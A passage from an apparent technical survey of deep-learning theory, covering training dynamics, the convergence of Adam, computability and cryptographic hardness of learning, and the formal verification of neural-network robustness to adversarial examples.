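These theorems describe what happens as the steps shrink towards zero over an endless run. A real run has a fixed number of steps, and many of them may be large. For a loss with constant curvature h, each step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − αh. If α is above 2/h, that factor is below −1, so the parameters jump from one side of the minimum to the other and land further away each time.

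In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks commonly train at this limit when gradient descent uses the whole training set and a constant step size. The largest curvature rose until it reached about 2/α and then stayed there or slightly above. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. The classical argument doesn't explain why the loss kept falling, because it applies only when the curvature stays below 2/α.

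A model with two weights shows how a run can survive. Let the output be ab, the right answer 1 and the loss (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the largest curvature there is a² + b². With α = 0.5 the limit is 4, so the minimum at a = 2, b = 0.5, with curvature 4.25, is unstable. Write r for the error ab − 1. One step of gradient descent changes the difference between the squared weights by an exact factor:

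a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − α²r²)

The oscillation therefore makes the weights more equal, which lowers the curvature. When training starts from a = 2 and b = 0.52, the error grows from 0.04 to about 0.2 over about 20 steps, then shrinks toward zero. Training ends at a different minimum, where the curvature is about 3.8.

In larger networks, the curvature also tends to rise during training, and the two effects balance near 2/α. Cohen, Alex Damian and colleagues described this balance in 2024 using central flows. If the parameters oscillate with variance σ² in the direction of the largest curvature S, the average gradient contains an extra term, (σ²/2)∇S, which pushes the parameters towards lower curvature. The central flow is a smooth path that includes this push, with σ² just large enough to keep S at 2/α. It accurately predicted the averaged course of training for several kinds of network,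 but its derivation is not rigorous. With small random batches, the curvature of the full loss usually settles below 2/α. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano reported in 2024 that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient is near 2/α instead.

For convex functions, steps above the limit can provably help. Kim and colleagues trace how computer-generated certificates led to Benjamin Grimmer's gradient descent with occasional long steps and to the "silver" schedule of Jason Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo. The silver schedule mixes short steps with some longer than 2/β. After N steps, its error shrinks roughly like 1/N^1.27, compared with 1/N for constant steps.

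The assumption that parameters stay bounded can also fail in practice. Classifiers usually train on a logarithmic loss that is never exactly zero. Once a network gets every training example right, it can often keep lowering this loss by making its weights larger. The weights can then grow without bound even though the loss converges, unless the developer adds a penalty on their size.

### Stationary points and Adam

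A stationary point can have a high loss. In the model with two weights, the gradient is zero at a = b = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1/2. This is a saddle point, so the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Random starting points and noise usually keep training away from such points. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent on a Generic Definable Function Converges to a Minimizer* (2021) proves convergence to a local minimum for "generic" functions, which exclude exceptional cases that adding a small random linear term would remove. A local minimum can still have a high loss, and whether any fast algorithm can find a good one is a separate question. A low training loss doesn't ensure a low true error either, as the experiment with random labels showed.

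Most large models are trained with Adam or a relative of it instead of plain SGD. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by about −αm/√v, where α is the learning rate. Parameters with small gradients therefore take larger steps than they would under SGD.

Adam's original convergence proof, from 2014, was wrong. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues gave a counterexample with one parameter x between −1 and 1. The slope is a large number C on every third step and −1 on the other two. If C is above 2, the average slope is positive and the best value of x is −1. But dividing by √v shrinks the rare large slope to about the size of the others, so the two small slopes together outweigh it, and for some settings Adam converges to 1, the worst value. Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified version, AMSGrad,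 in which the divisor never shrinks. Wang and colleagues put its convergence proof, among others, into Lean.

Later work proved convergence results for the original method under certain conditions. Yushun Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that Adam gets close to stationary points if the average v has a long enough memory. How long depends on the problem, so a setting that works for one loss can fail for another. In 2023 Nachuan Xiao and colleagues used conservative fields to prove convergence for a family of Adam-like methods on losses with corners, again with shrinking steps. With a constant step size, Adam has its own edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found in 2022 that, at the usual settings and with the whole training set, the curvature divided by √v settles near 38/α. For newer optimisers, the theory has often come after the method. For example, an automated search over programs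 produced Lion in 2023, and researchers analysed its convergence afterwards.

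## If a good model exists, can an algorithm find it?

Convergence proofs show at best that training approaches a stationary point, but a much better model may exist elsewhere. The best-known result about whether a good model exists is the universal approximation theorem, which covers networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation function. With enough hidden units, these networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a weighted sum of polynomials of degree m has degree at most m, however many units the layer has.

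If a function has one input between 0 and 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, a network with 50 ReLU units can approximate it to within 0.01 by connecting its values at equally spaced points with 50 line segments. With ten inputs, a grid with the same spacing has about 10¹⁷ cells.

The construction uses the function's values at the grid points, but a learner has only labelled examples. The theorem gives no method for computing weights from those examples. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) asked whether such a method must exist. They present their answers as progress on finding the limits of artificial intelligence, the 18th problem on Steve Smale's list of mathematical problems for the 21st century.

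### Robust networks that a fixed design misses

Their first theorem uses rules that depend only on an input's first coordinate, x₁. Each rule has a number a between 1/2 and 1, and answers "yes" if a/x₁, rounded up, is odd. The inputs therefore fall into alternating "yes" and "no" stripes that get thinner towards x₁ = 0. The thousandth stripe is at most about a millionth wide.

The examples lie inside the stripes, and their second coordinate, x₂, is a tiny number δ in the "yes" stripes and 0 in the "no" stripes. A network can therefore output x₂/δ and get every example right, in training and in testing. But lowering x₂ by δ turns its "yes" answers into "no", even though the correct answers don't change.

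Other networks of the same design do no better. If we take one point from each of 3,030 neighbouring stripes, all with x₂ = 0, the right answers alternate along a line. Along any line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units has at most 101 straight pieces. A straight piece can cross 1/2 only once, so any three neighbouring points on one piece include a mistake, and the network makes more than 900 mistakes in total. If it gets all the original examples right, every one of these mistakes is on a "yes" example that has moved by δ. A larger network could follow the stripes and ignore x₂, which would make it robust to very small changes.

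The full theorem fixes a rule of this kind and a perturbation size ε, then chooses a distribution of inputs. For every network design, every failure probability p and every number q, the following holds with probability above 1 − p over r training and s test examples:

- Some network of that design minimises the training loss and gets every example right.
- Every network of that design goes wrong on at least q of the examples under a single shift smaller than ε, which changes at most two coordinates.
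- Some other network is right about every example and everything within a small distance of it.

The condition on the amount of data is

r + s ≥ C · max( p⁻³, q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2) )

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers and C is a constant. Since the distribution comes before the design, the same source of data eventually defeats every fixed design. Adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered inputs, can't help while the design stays fixed.

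The amount of data needed grows very fast with the size of the network. If we leave out C and take q = 1, the second term is about 1,000 for one hidden layer of 100 units, but about 10⁴⁵ for ten layers of 1,000 units. No dataset comes near that size, so the theorem doesn't apply to large deep networks in practice. The theorem also guarantees the other network's robustness only at a small distance, which shrinks 10,000-fold when the data grow tenfold.

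The theorem covers uncountably many rules, all differing only in the number a, so their quantity doesn't show that they are typical. The mechanism is more plausible than the stripes. A feature can predict the label well and still be fragile, and nothing in ordinary training discourages its use. Making the network larger doesn't change this, because the fragile solution still has zero training error.

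### Minimisers that no algorithm can compute

The second theorem of Bastounis and colleagues is about training. It uses a model of computation with inexact inputs, as Smale recommended. The algorithm can obtain every training input to within 2^(−k), for any k, but never the exact real numbers, and it must succeed whichever valid approximations it receives. It must find a network of a given design whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible, and return that network's outputs on the training inputs.

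The stripes show why this can be impossible. If δ is above zero, however small, a network can fit all the labels by giving x₂ a weight of 1/δ. If δ is exactly zero, all the points lie on a line, and with enough points, every network of that design is off by at least 1/2 on at least one point. An algorithm must stop after finitely many requests. If every second coordinate has looked like 0 by then, it has to give the same answer for δ = 0 as for a δ too small to notice, and that answer is wrong in one of the two cases. An algorithm that uses random numbers can't be right more than half the time in both cases.

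More exactly, for any rule from a certain uncountable family, any design, any number of examples r ≥ 3(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…, any randomised algorithm and any p below 1/2, there are training sets for which an exact minimiser exists but the algorithm's answer is wrong by about 1/4 or more with probability above p. These training sets depend on the algorithm. The proof also covers idealised algorithms more powerful than any computer, so poor local minima are not the cause.

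Bastounis and colleagues defend the model by pointing out that computers round even a number like 1/3, and that a rounded calculation is often equivalent to an exact one on slightly different inputs. But the numbers in a data file are exact. For a ReLU network with squared error, "some weights give a loss below 0.01" is a statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, so an algorithm can decide whether it is true. By testing a series of such statements, a very slow algorithm can find a near-minimiser for the stored data.

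The impossibility result also requires weights of unlimited size. If the weights have any fixed limit, the loss changes at a bounded rate as the data and weights change, so trying every point on a fine enough grid of weights finds a near-minimiser even from approximate data. A network that relies on differences too small to measure would be useless anyway. The theorem rules out a training algorithm guaranteed to work on all real-valued data, but it gives little reason to expect trouble on typical problems.

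An exact minimiser can be uncomputable even when the lowest loss is computable. *Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) proves a general theorem of this kind. A simple case is choosing x between −1 and 1 to maximise tx. The largest value is |t|, which is easy to compute. But the best x jumps from −1 to 1 as t passes zero, and an algorithm that is given only approximations of t can't make its answer jump. So no algorithm can guarantee, for every t, an answer within a fixed distance less than 1 of the best x.

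Lee and colleagues list neural networks, linear programs and portfolio choice among the applications. They also note that a method can provably converge to the best solution and still have no computable stopping rule, as with Specker's sequence. This matters less to a developer who wants a low loss rather than particular weights. In the example, the wrong x is almost as good as the right one when t is close to zero.

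### Learners that are programs

PAC learning allows any function as a learner. In 2020 Sushant Agarwal and colleagues asked what changes if the learner must be a program, with no limit on its running time. They found a class that is PAC learnable but has no such learner. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Akbari and Harrison-Trainor, 2025) describes a simpler version, in which all computer programs are numbered. For every pair of numbers e and s where program e stops within s steps, the class has a rule that accepts only the numbers 2e and 2s + 1. A program can list these rules, and the VC dimension is at most 2.

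If a program could learn this class and always return one of its rules, it could decide which programs stop, much like the learner that minimises training error in the ACA₀ example. Given a long sample in which every example is "2e, yes", it would return a rule that accepts 2e exactly when program e stops. Sterkenburg proved in 2022 that returning rules from outside the class doesn't help.

Valentino Delle Rose and colleagues found in 2023 what a class needs to have a computable learner that may return rules from outside the class. For some number d, a program must be able to take any d + 1 inputs and produce a labelling of them that no rule in the class gives. A finite VC dimension guarantees only that such a labelling exists.

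The class in the counterexample changes if the programs are numbered differently, but half-planes don't depend on any numbering. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor argue that natural classes are like half-planes in this way and therefore have computable learners. They make this precise with oracles, which are black boxes that answer a fixed set of questions, possibly ones that no program can answer. Two oracles are equivalent if a program with access to either one can compute the other's answers. A definition is degree-invariant if it gives the same class of rules for equivalent oracles. The definition of half-planes with computable boundaries is degree-invariant, but the definition based on stopping programs is not, because program number 17 may stop with one oracle and run forever with an equivalent one.

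They proved that if a definition is degree-invariant, and for every oracle it gives a PAC-learnable class whose rules a program can list, then there is an oracle b such that programs with access to b, or to any more powerful oracle, can learn the class. For any sample, the lowest training error that a rule in the class achieves is one of finitely many fractions. By a theorem of Donald Martin, this fraction is the same for all sufficiently powerful oracles. There are countably many samples, so one oracle can store the fraction for each. The learner looks up the fraction for its sample and goes through the list until it finds a rule that achieves it.

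The last step, from learning with an oracle to learning without one, is an informal argument rather than a proof. Standard arguments about computation remain valid if every program gets the same oracle. So if a natural class had no computable learner, the proof of that should still work with a powerful oracle, which would contradict the theorem. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't cover some natural problems. One is Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. It is undecidable and doesn't depend on a numbering of programs, but there is no way to give a polynomial an oracle. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor also construct a degree-invariant family of learnable classes that has no computable learner if the learner may only output rules from the class, though no program can list those rules.

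For ReLU networks, a program can find the lowest training error without this argument, because whether some weights give certain labels to certain points is another decidable statement about real numbers. On a real computer, a program could try every setting of the weights. But a billion 16-bit parameters have 2^(16 billion) settings, so the practical obstacle is time.

### Learning that takes too long

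Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that deciding whether a network of three threshold units can fit a training set is NP-complete. The result applies only to learners that must return a network of that shape. A learner that can return a larger network may have an easier task, and large networks usually fit their training data without difficulty. Researchers use cryptographic assumptions to rule out fast learners regardless of what they return.

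In a public-key cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore make as many labelled examples as they like by encrypting random bits, with each encrypted message as the input and its bit as the label. A model that does well on new examples can decrypt messages without being given the key. If small networks can express decryption, then a small network with the secret key built into its weights labels every example correctly. But if the cryptosystem is secure, no fast algorithm can learn such networks from examples.

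Many such cryptosystems rely on learning with errors (LWE). The secret s is a list of n whole numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number a·s + e modulo q, where a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. For example, if q = 100, s = (12, 7) and a = (30, 41), then a·s = 647, which is 47 modulo 100, and an error of 2 makes it 49. Without the errors, one could find s from roughly n samples by solving linear equations, but the usual way of solving them magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. The standard assumption is that no fast algorithm can even tell LWE samples from samples in which the last number is completely random.

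On this assumption, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved in 2009 that no fast algorithm learns intersections of many halfspaces, where a halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the halfspaces are wᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, a point x lies in all of them exactly when

ReLU(w₁·x − b₁) + ReLU(w₂·x − b₂) + … = 0

The left-hand side is a network with one hidden layer and one unit per halfspace, so such networks are at least as hard to learn. In 2024, Stefan Tiegel showed under a stronger assumption that learning is already hard when the number of halfspaces grows slightly faster than log log N for N inputs.

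*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) extends hardness results to simpler rules. A κ-junta is a rule about N bits that depends on only κ of them. With N = 1,000 and κ = 10, the union bound shows that about 15,300 noise-free examples are enough for an error of 5% with 95% confidence. But the obvious method checks every possible set of ten bits, which is about 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

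For κ = log N, this method takes N^(O(log N)) steps, or N to a power proportional to log N. Vardi proved that no method can do much better if LWE takes fully exponential time, meaning that no algorithm solves it in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Under that assumption, the power of N must grow at least about as fast as log N/(log log N)². The same holds for decision trees with up to N leaves, which reach an answer by checking one bit at a time. These results apply even to learners that may return any rule and need only do slightly better than guessing.

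The theorems apply to learners that must succeed on every input distribution. The hard distributions come from cryptographic samples, which have little in common with photographs or text. However, Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2023, under a stronger version of the LWE assumption, that learning a single halfspace or ReLU unit is hard even with simple Gaussian inputs if the labels need not fit any rule in the class.

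### Do the assumptions still hold?

All these results are conditional. An unconditional proof that small networks are hard to learn would show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a small network that fits any sample whenever one exists.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses. Many researchers had considered a related problem about triangles in sparse graphs one of the most reliably hard in the field. Because earlier work had linked these problems, a single algorithm refuted several hypotheses at once. None of the learning results above depends on those hypotheses.

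Later that month, two results refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time even for formulas with three variables per clause. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. The next day Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published an algorithm with a proof formalised in Lean. The results also refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3SUM result had left intact. Neither shows that P = NP, since 2^(o(n)) can still be far larger than any fixed power of n. Neither has a practical use yet. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

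No attack has broken LWE so far, but the attacks are getting closer to doing so. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) solves versions with very small secrets and errors in 2^(O(n/ln ln n)) steps on an ordinary computer. Vardi assumes larger errors, of size about √n, so this result doesn't contradict either of his assumptions. Extending the attack to errors of that size would refute his stronger assumption, that LWE takes fully exponential time, but not his weaker one, which only excludes algorithms that take 2^(O(n^β)) steps for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1. With β = 2/3, the weaker assumption still implies that juntas on about √(log N) · (log log N)² bits are hard to learn.

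On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in n^(O(log n)) steps. In these problems, the random lists have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the advantage appears only when the structured components are far larger than in current encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

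The learning results use plain LWE, without the extra structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on plain LWE, quantum or classical, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts that Chen claimed in April 2024 to have a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, and that Zhang proposed replacements for two of its steps in September 2025. A working quantum algorithm would not contradict Vardi's assumptions, which concern ordinary randomised algorithms, but it would remove much of the evidence for them. The proof that LWE is as hard as certain older lattice problems relies on those problems being hard for quantum computers.

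The rest of the evidence for LWE, as for 3SUM, is that attacks on it have failed. But some hardness results don't depend on LWE. In 2016 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that logical formulas written as an "or" of "and"s are hard to learn if no algorithm can quickly certify that random satisfiability formulas have no solution. The new satisfiability algorithms are too slow to refute that assumption. Breaking LWE would also not produce a fast learner, because the proofs only show how to turn fast learners into attacks on LWE. We would lose the proof that these learning problems are hard, but they could still be hard.

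## Can a network be proved robust to small changes in its input?

In the striped example of Bastounis and colleagues, a network gets every example right by using a feature so faint that a tiny shift reverses its answers. Networks trained on photographs have a similar weakness. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make accurate image classifiers fail by changing the pixels too little for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the best-known case in 2014. Their network classified an image as a panda with 58% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by at most 0.7% of the brightness range, the network classified the image as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

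Goodfellow and colleagues found the change by using backpropagation to compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, instead of each weight. They moved every value by the same small amount, in whichever direction raised the loss. The effects of these small shifts add up across the image. If a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.01, then shifting each value by 0.007 in its worst direction changes the score by about 10.5.

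The main reason for wanting a proof is that when one attack fails, a better one may still succeed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven worked by making the slopes useless to an attacker. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Suppose a network gives each label k a score Nₖ(x) and correctly gives the input x the label c. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

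for all x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then N_c(x′) > Nₖ(x′) for every k ≠ c

The property is local because no useful classifier can have it at every input. If one photograph changes gradually into another with a different label, the network's answer has to switch at some point, and the network isn't robust at inputs near that point. Researchers therefore test the formula at particular inputs, such as the images in a test set.

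### ReLU networks and linear arithmetic

How hard the formula is to decide depends on the activation function. If a ReLU unit receives z and returns y, then

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

Everything else in the network is a weighted sum with known weights, so the robustness formula never multiplies two unknowns. It can therefore be written in linear real arithmetic, the logic of addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers. The formula for finding good weights is harder because it multiplies unknown weights together. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that the same logic can express other useful properties, such as that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or that a small network always gives the same label as the large one it replaces.

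An algorithm can decide every statement in this logic. Bollig's proof represents real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and constructs a simple machine that reads the digits of several numbers in parallel. The machine can check addition by tracking the carry, and it can be combined with others to handle "and", "not" and "there is". Another algorithm then checks whether the final machine accepts any input.

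Deciding whether an adversarial example exists for a ReLU network is nevertheless NP-complete, and the proof turns logical formulas into networks. Take a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or C", and let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. For "not A", the network uses 1 − a in place of a. Adding up these expressions gives the number of clauses that are true. An input could also be a fraction, so the network has a second kind of output,

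ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5

which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. A formula with m clauses can therefore be made true exactly when some input gives m on the first output and 0 on all the others. A fast method for answering such questions about networks would be a fast method for satisfiability.

Guy Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. In the worst case, it has to rule out every combination of active and inactive units, and n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. However, the networks in the reduction are artificial, and verifiers often do much better on trained networks.

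### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's open problem

The question can't be expressed in linear arithmetic when a network uses the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sigmoid unit with input z and output y satisfies y(1 + e^z) = e^z, which contains a product of unknowns and an exponential. Alfred Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers covers multiplication, and he asked whether an algorithm still exists when the exponential function is added. Wilkie's theorem, which implies that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension, shows that the sets definable with exponentials are well behaved, but it doesn't provide an algorithm.

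An algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide robustness for sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved a converse for networks that may use four activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm that could verify all such networks would solve Tarski's problem. The proof recovers the logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

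σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

where σ is the sigmoid. The inverse functions are available because a verification question can require a unit to have the output x and then refer to its input. Logarithms give multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and reading the logarithm backwards gives the exponential.

The remaining obstacle was that verification questions have the form "there is an input such that…", while Tarski's problem allows any mixture of "for all" and "there is". Isac and colleagues overcome this with the function e^(1/(1+x²)), for which Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown how to rewrite any statement using only "there is". The proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks that use sigmoid or tanh without NLReLU, verification might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

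Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues explain the difficulty in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* with the simple problem of deciding whether p(ln 2, ln 3, ln 5) is positive for a given polynomial p with rational coefficients. A computer can calculate the value to more and more digits until its sign is clear, but if the value is exactly zero, the calculation never ends. Schanuel's conjecture implies that the value is zero only if p is the zero polynomial.

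In its general form, the conjecture concerns any k numbers for which no sum of rational multiples equals zero unless every coefficient is zero. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials there are k that together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients. A proof would settle many old questions, such as whether e and π satisfy such an equation together. Number theorists in the 1970s thought the conjecture very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and Karimov and colleagues report that little has changed.

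Both problems are still open. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. They show that, under the conjecture, every true statement in the theory follows from the axioms of an ordered field, a rule that bounded definable sets have least upper bounds, and the facts that the exponential function is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0. An algorithm could then decide any statement by searching for a proof of it or of its negation. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) also describes decidability as a conjecture.

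This open problem matters less to a user than it might seem, because Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm already exists and its answers are correct whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the algorithm always stops. Without that guarantee, the algorithm may never stop in cases of exact coincidence, such as when two labels have equal scores at some input but the wrong one is not ahead at any input.

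Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, proved without the conjecture that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable under certain conditions. Their method replaces each input with its exponential, which turns the exponentials of weighted sums into products. One of the conditions, which they call mild, is that e^b must be rational for every bias b in the hidden layer. By a theorem from the 1880s, e^b is irrational for every rational b except 0, so a bias of 0.5 breaks the condition. The limits on the inputs have to meet a similar condition. Logarithms of fractions meet these conditions and can approximate any bias or limit as closely as needed, so the theorem covers an approximation of any such network but almost never the network as stored.

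Allowing a small error removes the difficulty for networks of any depth. Isac and colleagues show how to add a few units to a network so that a question about its outputs becomes whether a single output can reach zero. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is at least zero exactly when a and b are both at least zero. With an error tolerance ε, the question becomes whether the output can reach −ε. That version is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, according to earlier work they cite. But a verifier that allows this error may reject a network that is robust by a margin smaller than the tolerance.

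### Inputs of any length

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its internal state from each item to the next. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any computer program if its arithmetic is exact, because the digits of a single number in its state can serve as unlimited memory. So no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some input sequence makes it answer "yes". If the sequence has a fixed length, the network can be unrolled into an ordinary one with a copy of the same layers for each item, and the results for ordinary networks apply.

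Similar results hold for transformers, the networks behind current language models. In 2024 Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange proved that it is undecidable whether a transformer encoder with exact arithmetic accepts at least one text, when texts can have any length. The problem becomes decidable if each number has a fixed number of bits, though in some settings any algorithm needs at least exponential time. If the text length is fixed, exact verification again runs into Tarski's problem, because the usual attention mechanism multiplies computed quantities together and takes ratios of exponentials.

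Limiting the number of bits doesn't always make verification easier. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard for ReLU networks with rounded arithmetic and properties stated in terms of bits. That makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and probably harder than the version with exact numbers, which is NP-complete. But if a proof ignores rounding, rounding errors can make its conclusion false for the program that runs the network.

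### Bounds and branches

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if it also settles every question in finite time, with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", which can be a fair exchange for speed. (Isac and colleagues use a stricter definition of soundness, under which reported counterexamples must be genuine too.)

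The fastest sound method is interval propagation. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with two separate units, for x between 0 and 1. Each unit's output lies in [0, 1], so the method returns [−1, 1] for the difference, although the network's output is always 0. This range is sound but loose, because the method does not track that both units receive the same x. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

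Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. For x between 0 and 1, both units equal x, so a verifier that stores "x" instead of "between 0 and 1" computes x − x = 0. If x can be anywhere in [−1, 1], ReLU bends at 0, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower can be any line ax with a between 0 and 1. With a = 1/2, the difference of the two units is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by symmetry, at least −1/2, while plain intervals give [−1, 1].

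Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem. Both units equal x when x ≥ 0 and both are 0 when x ≤ 0, so the difference is 0 in either case. In a larger network, the verifier picks a unit whose input could have either sign and computes new bounds for each case. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there, and splits again if they don't. Once the sign of every unit's input is known, the network is linear on that region, and linear programming gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, but with n undecided units it may have to examine 2ⁿ cases.

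In practice, good bounds eliminate most of the cases. Katz and colleagues tested their 2017 verifier on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Some proofs took hours. Within a few years, the leading tools could settle each of the standard questions about the same networks in about two minutes or less.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with straight-line bounds whose slopes it adjusts on a graphics processor. The next round was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). Past problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of those problems let only a few pixels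 change. The competition has also used vision transformers with fewer than 100,000 weights each.

### Certified accuracy

A model's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which its answer is both correct and provably robust, so it can't exceed the model's ordinary accuracy. If the test inputs are i.i.d., Hoeffding's inequality applies to this share too, so a result on 10,000 images extends to new images from the same distribution with a margin of 1.36 points.

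Normally trained networks tend to have a certified accuracy near zero, because many of them are fragile and the bounds for the rest are loose. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the loss. In 2024 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with about 17 million weights on a mixture of two losses, one from an attack and the other from interval propagation. They then verified it with branch and bound. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.2% when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, and 35.4% when the limit was 8/255. Ordinary accuracy also fell, to 80.1% and 53.4%, while standard networks exceed 95%. SortNet, a special design from 2022, did somewhat better at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.4%.

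Randomised smoothing handles larger networks because it never looks inside them. Given any classifier f, it defines a new classifier g. To label x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and g(x) is the label that f gives most often to the noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label has probability at least p_A, and every other label at most p_B, then g gives the same label to every input within a distance of

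R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

from x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The case p_B = 1 − p_A, where R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), shows why. Moving x by a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the top label loses the most probability when f assigns it to everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For the label to start with probability p_A, that boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, and the probability falls to one half only when x reaches it. Since this is the worst case, g's prediction cannot change within that distance, whatever f is. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58.

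Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate therefore had a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, one can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling that radius at the same noise level would take almost 5 × 10¹⁴ copies.

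Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a network of about 26 million weights. They tested 500 images, so the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is about 6 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71% in 2022 by first removing the noise with an image-generating network. Their two networks have about 860 million weights in total.

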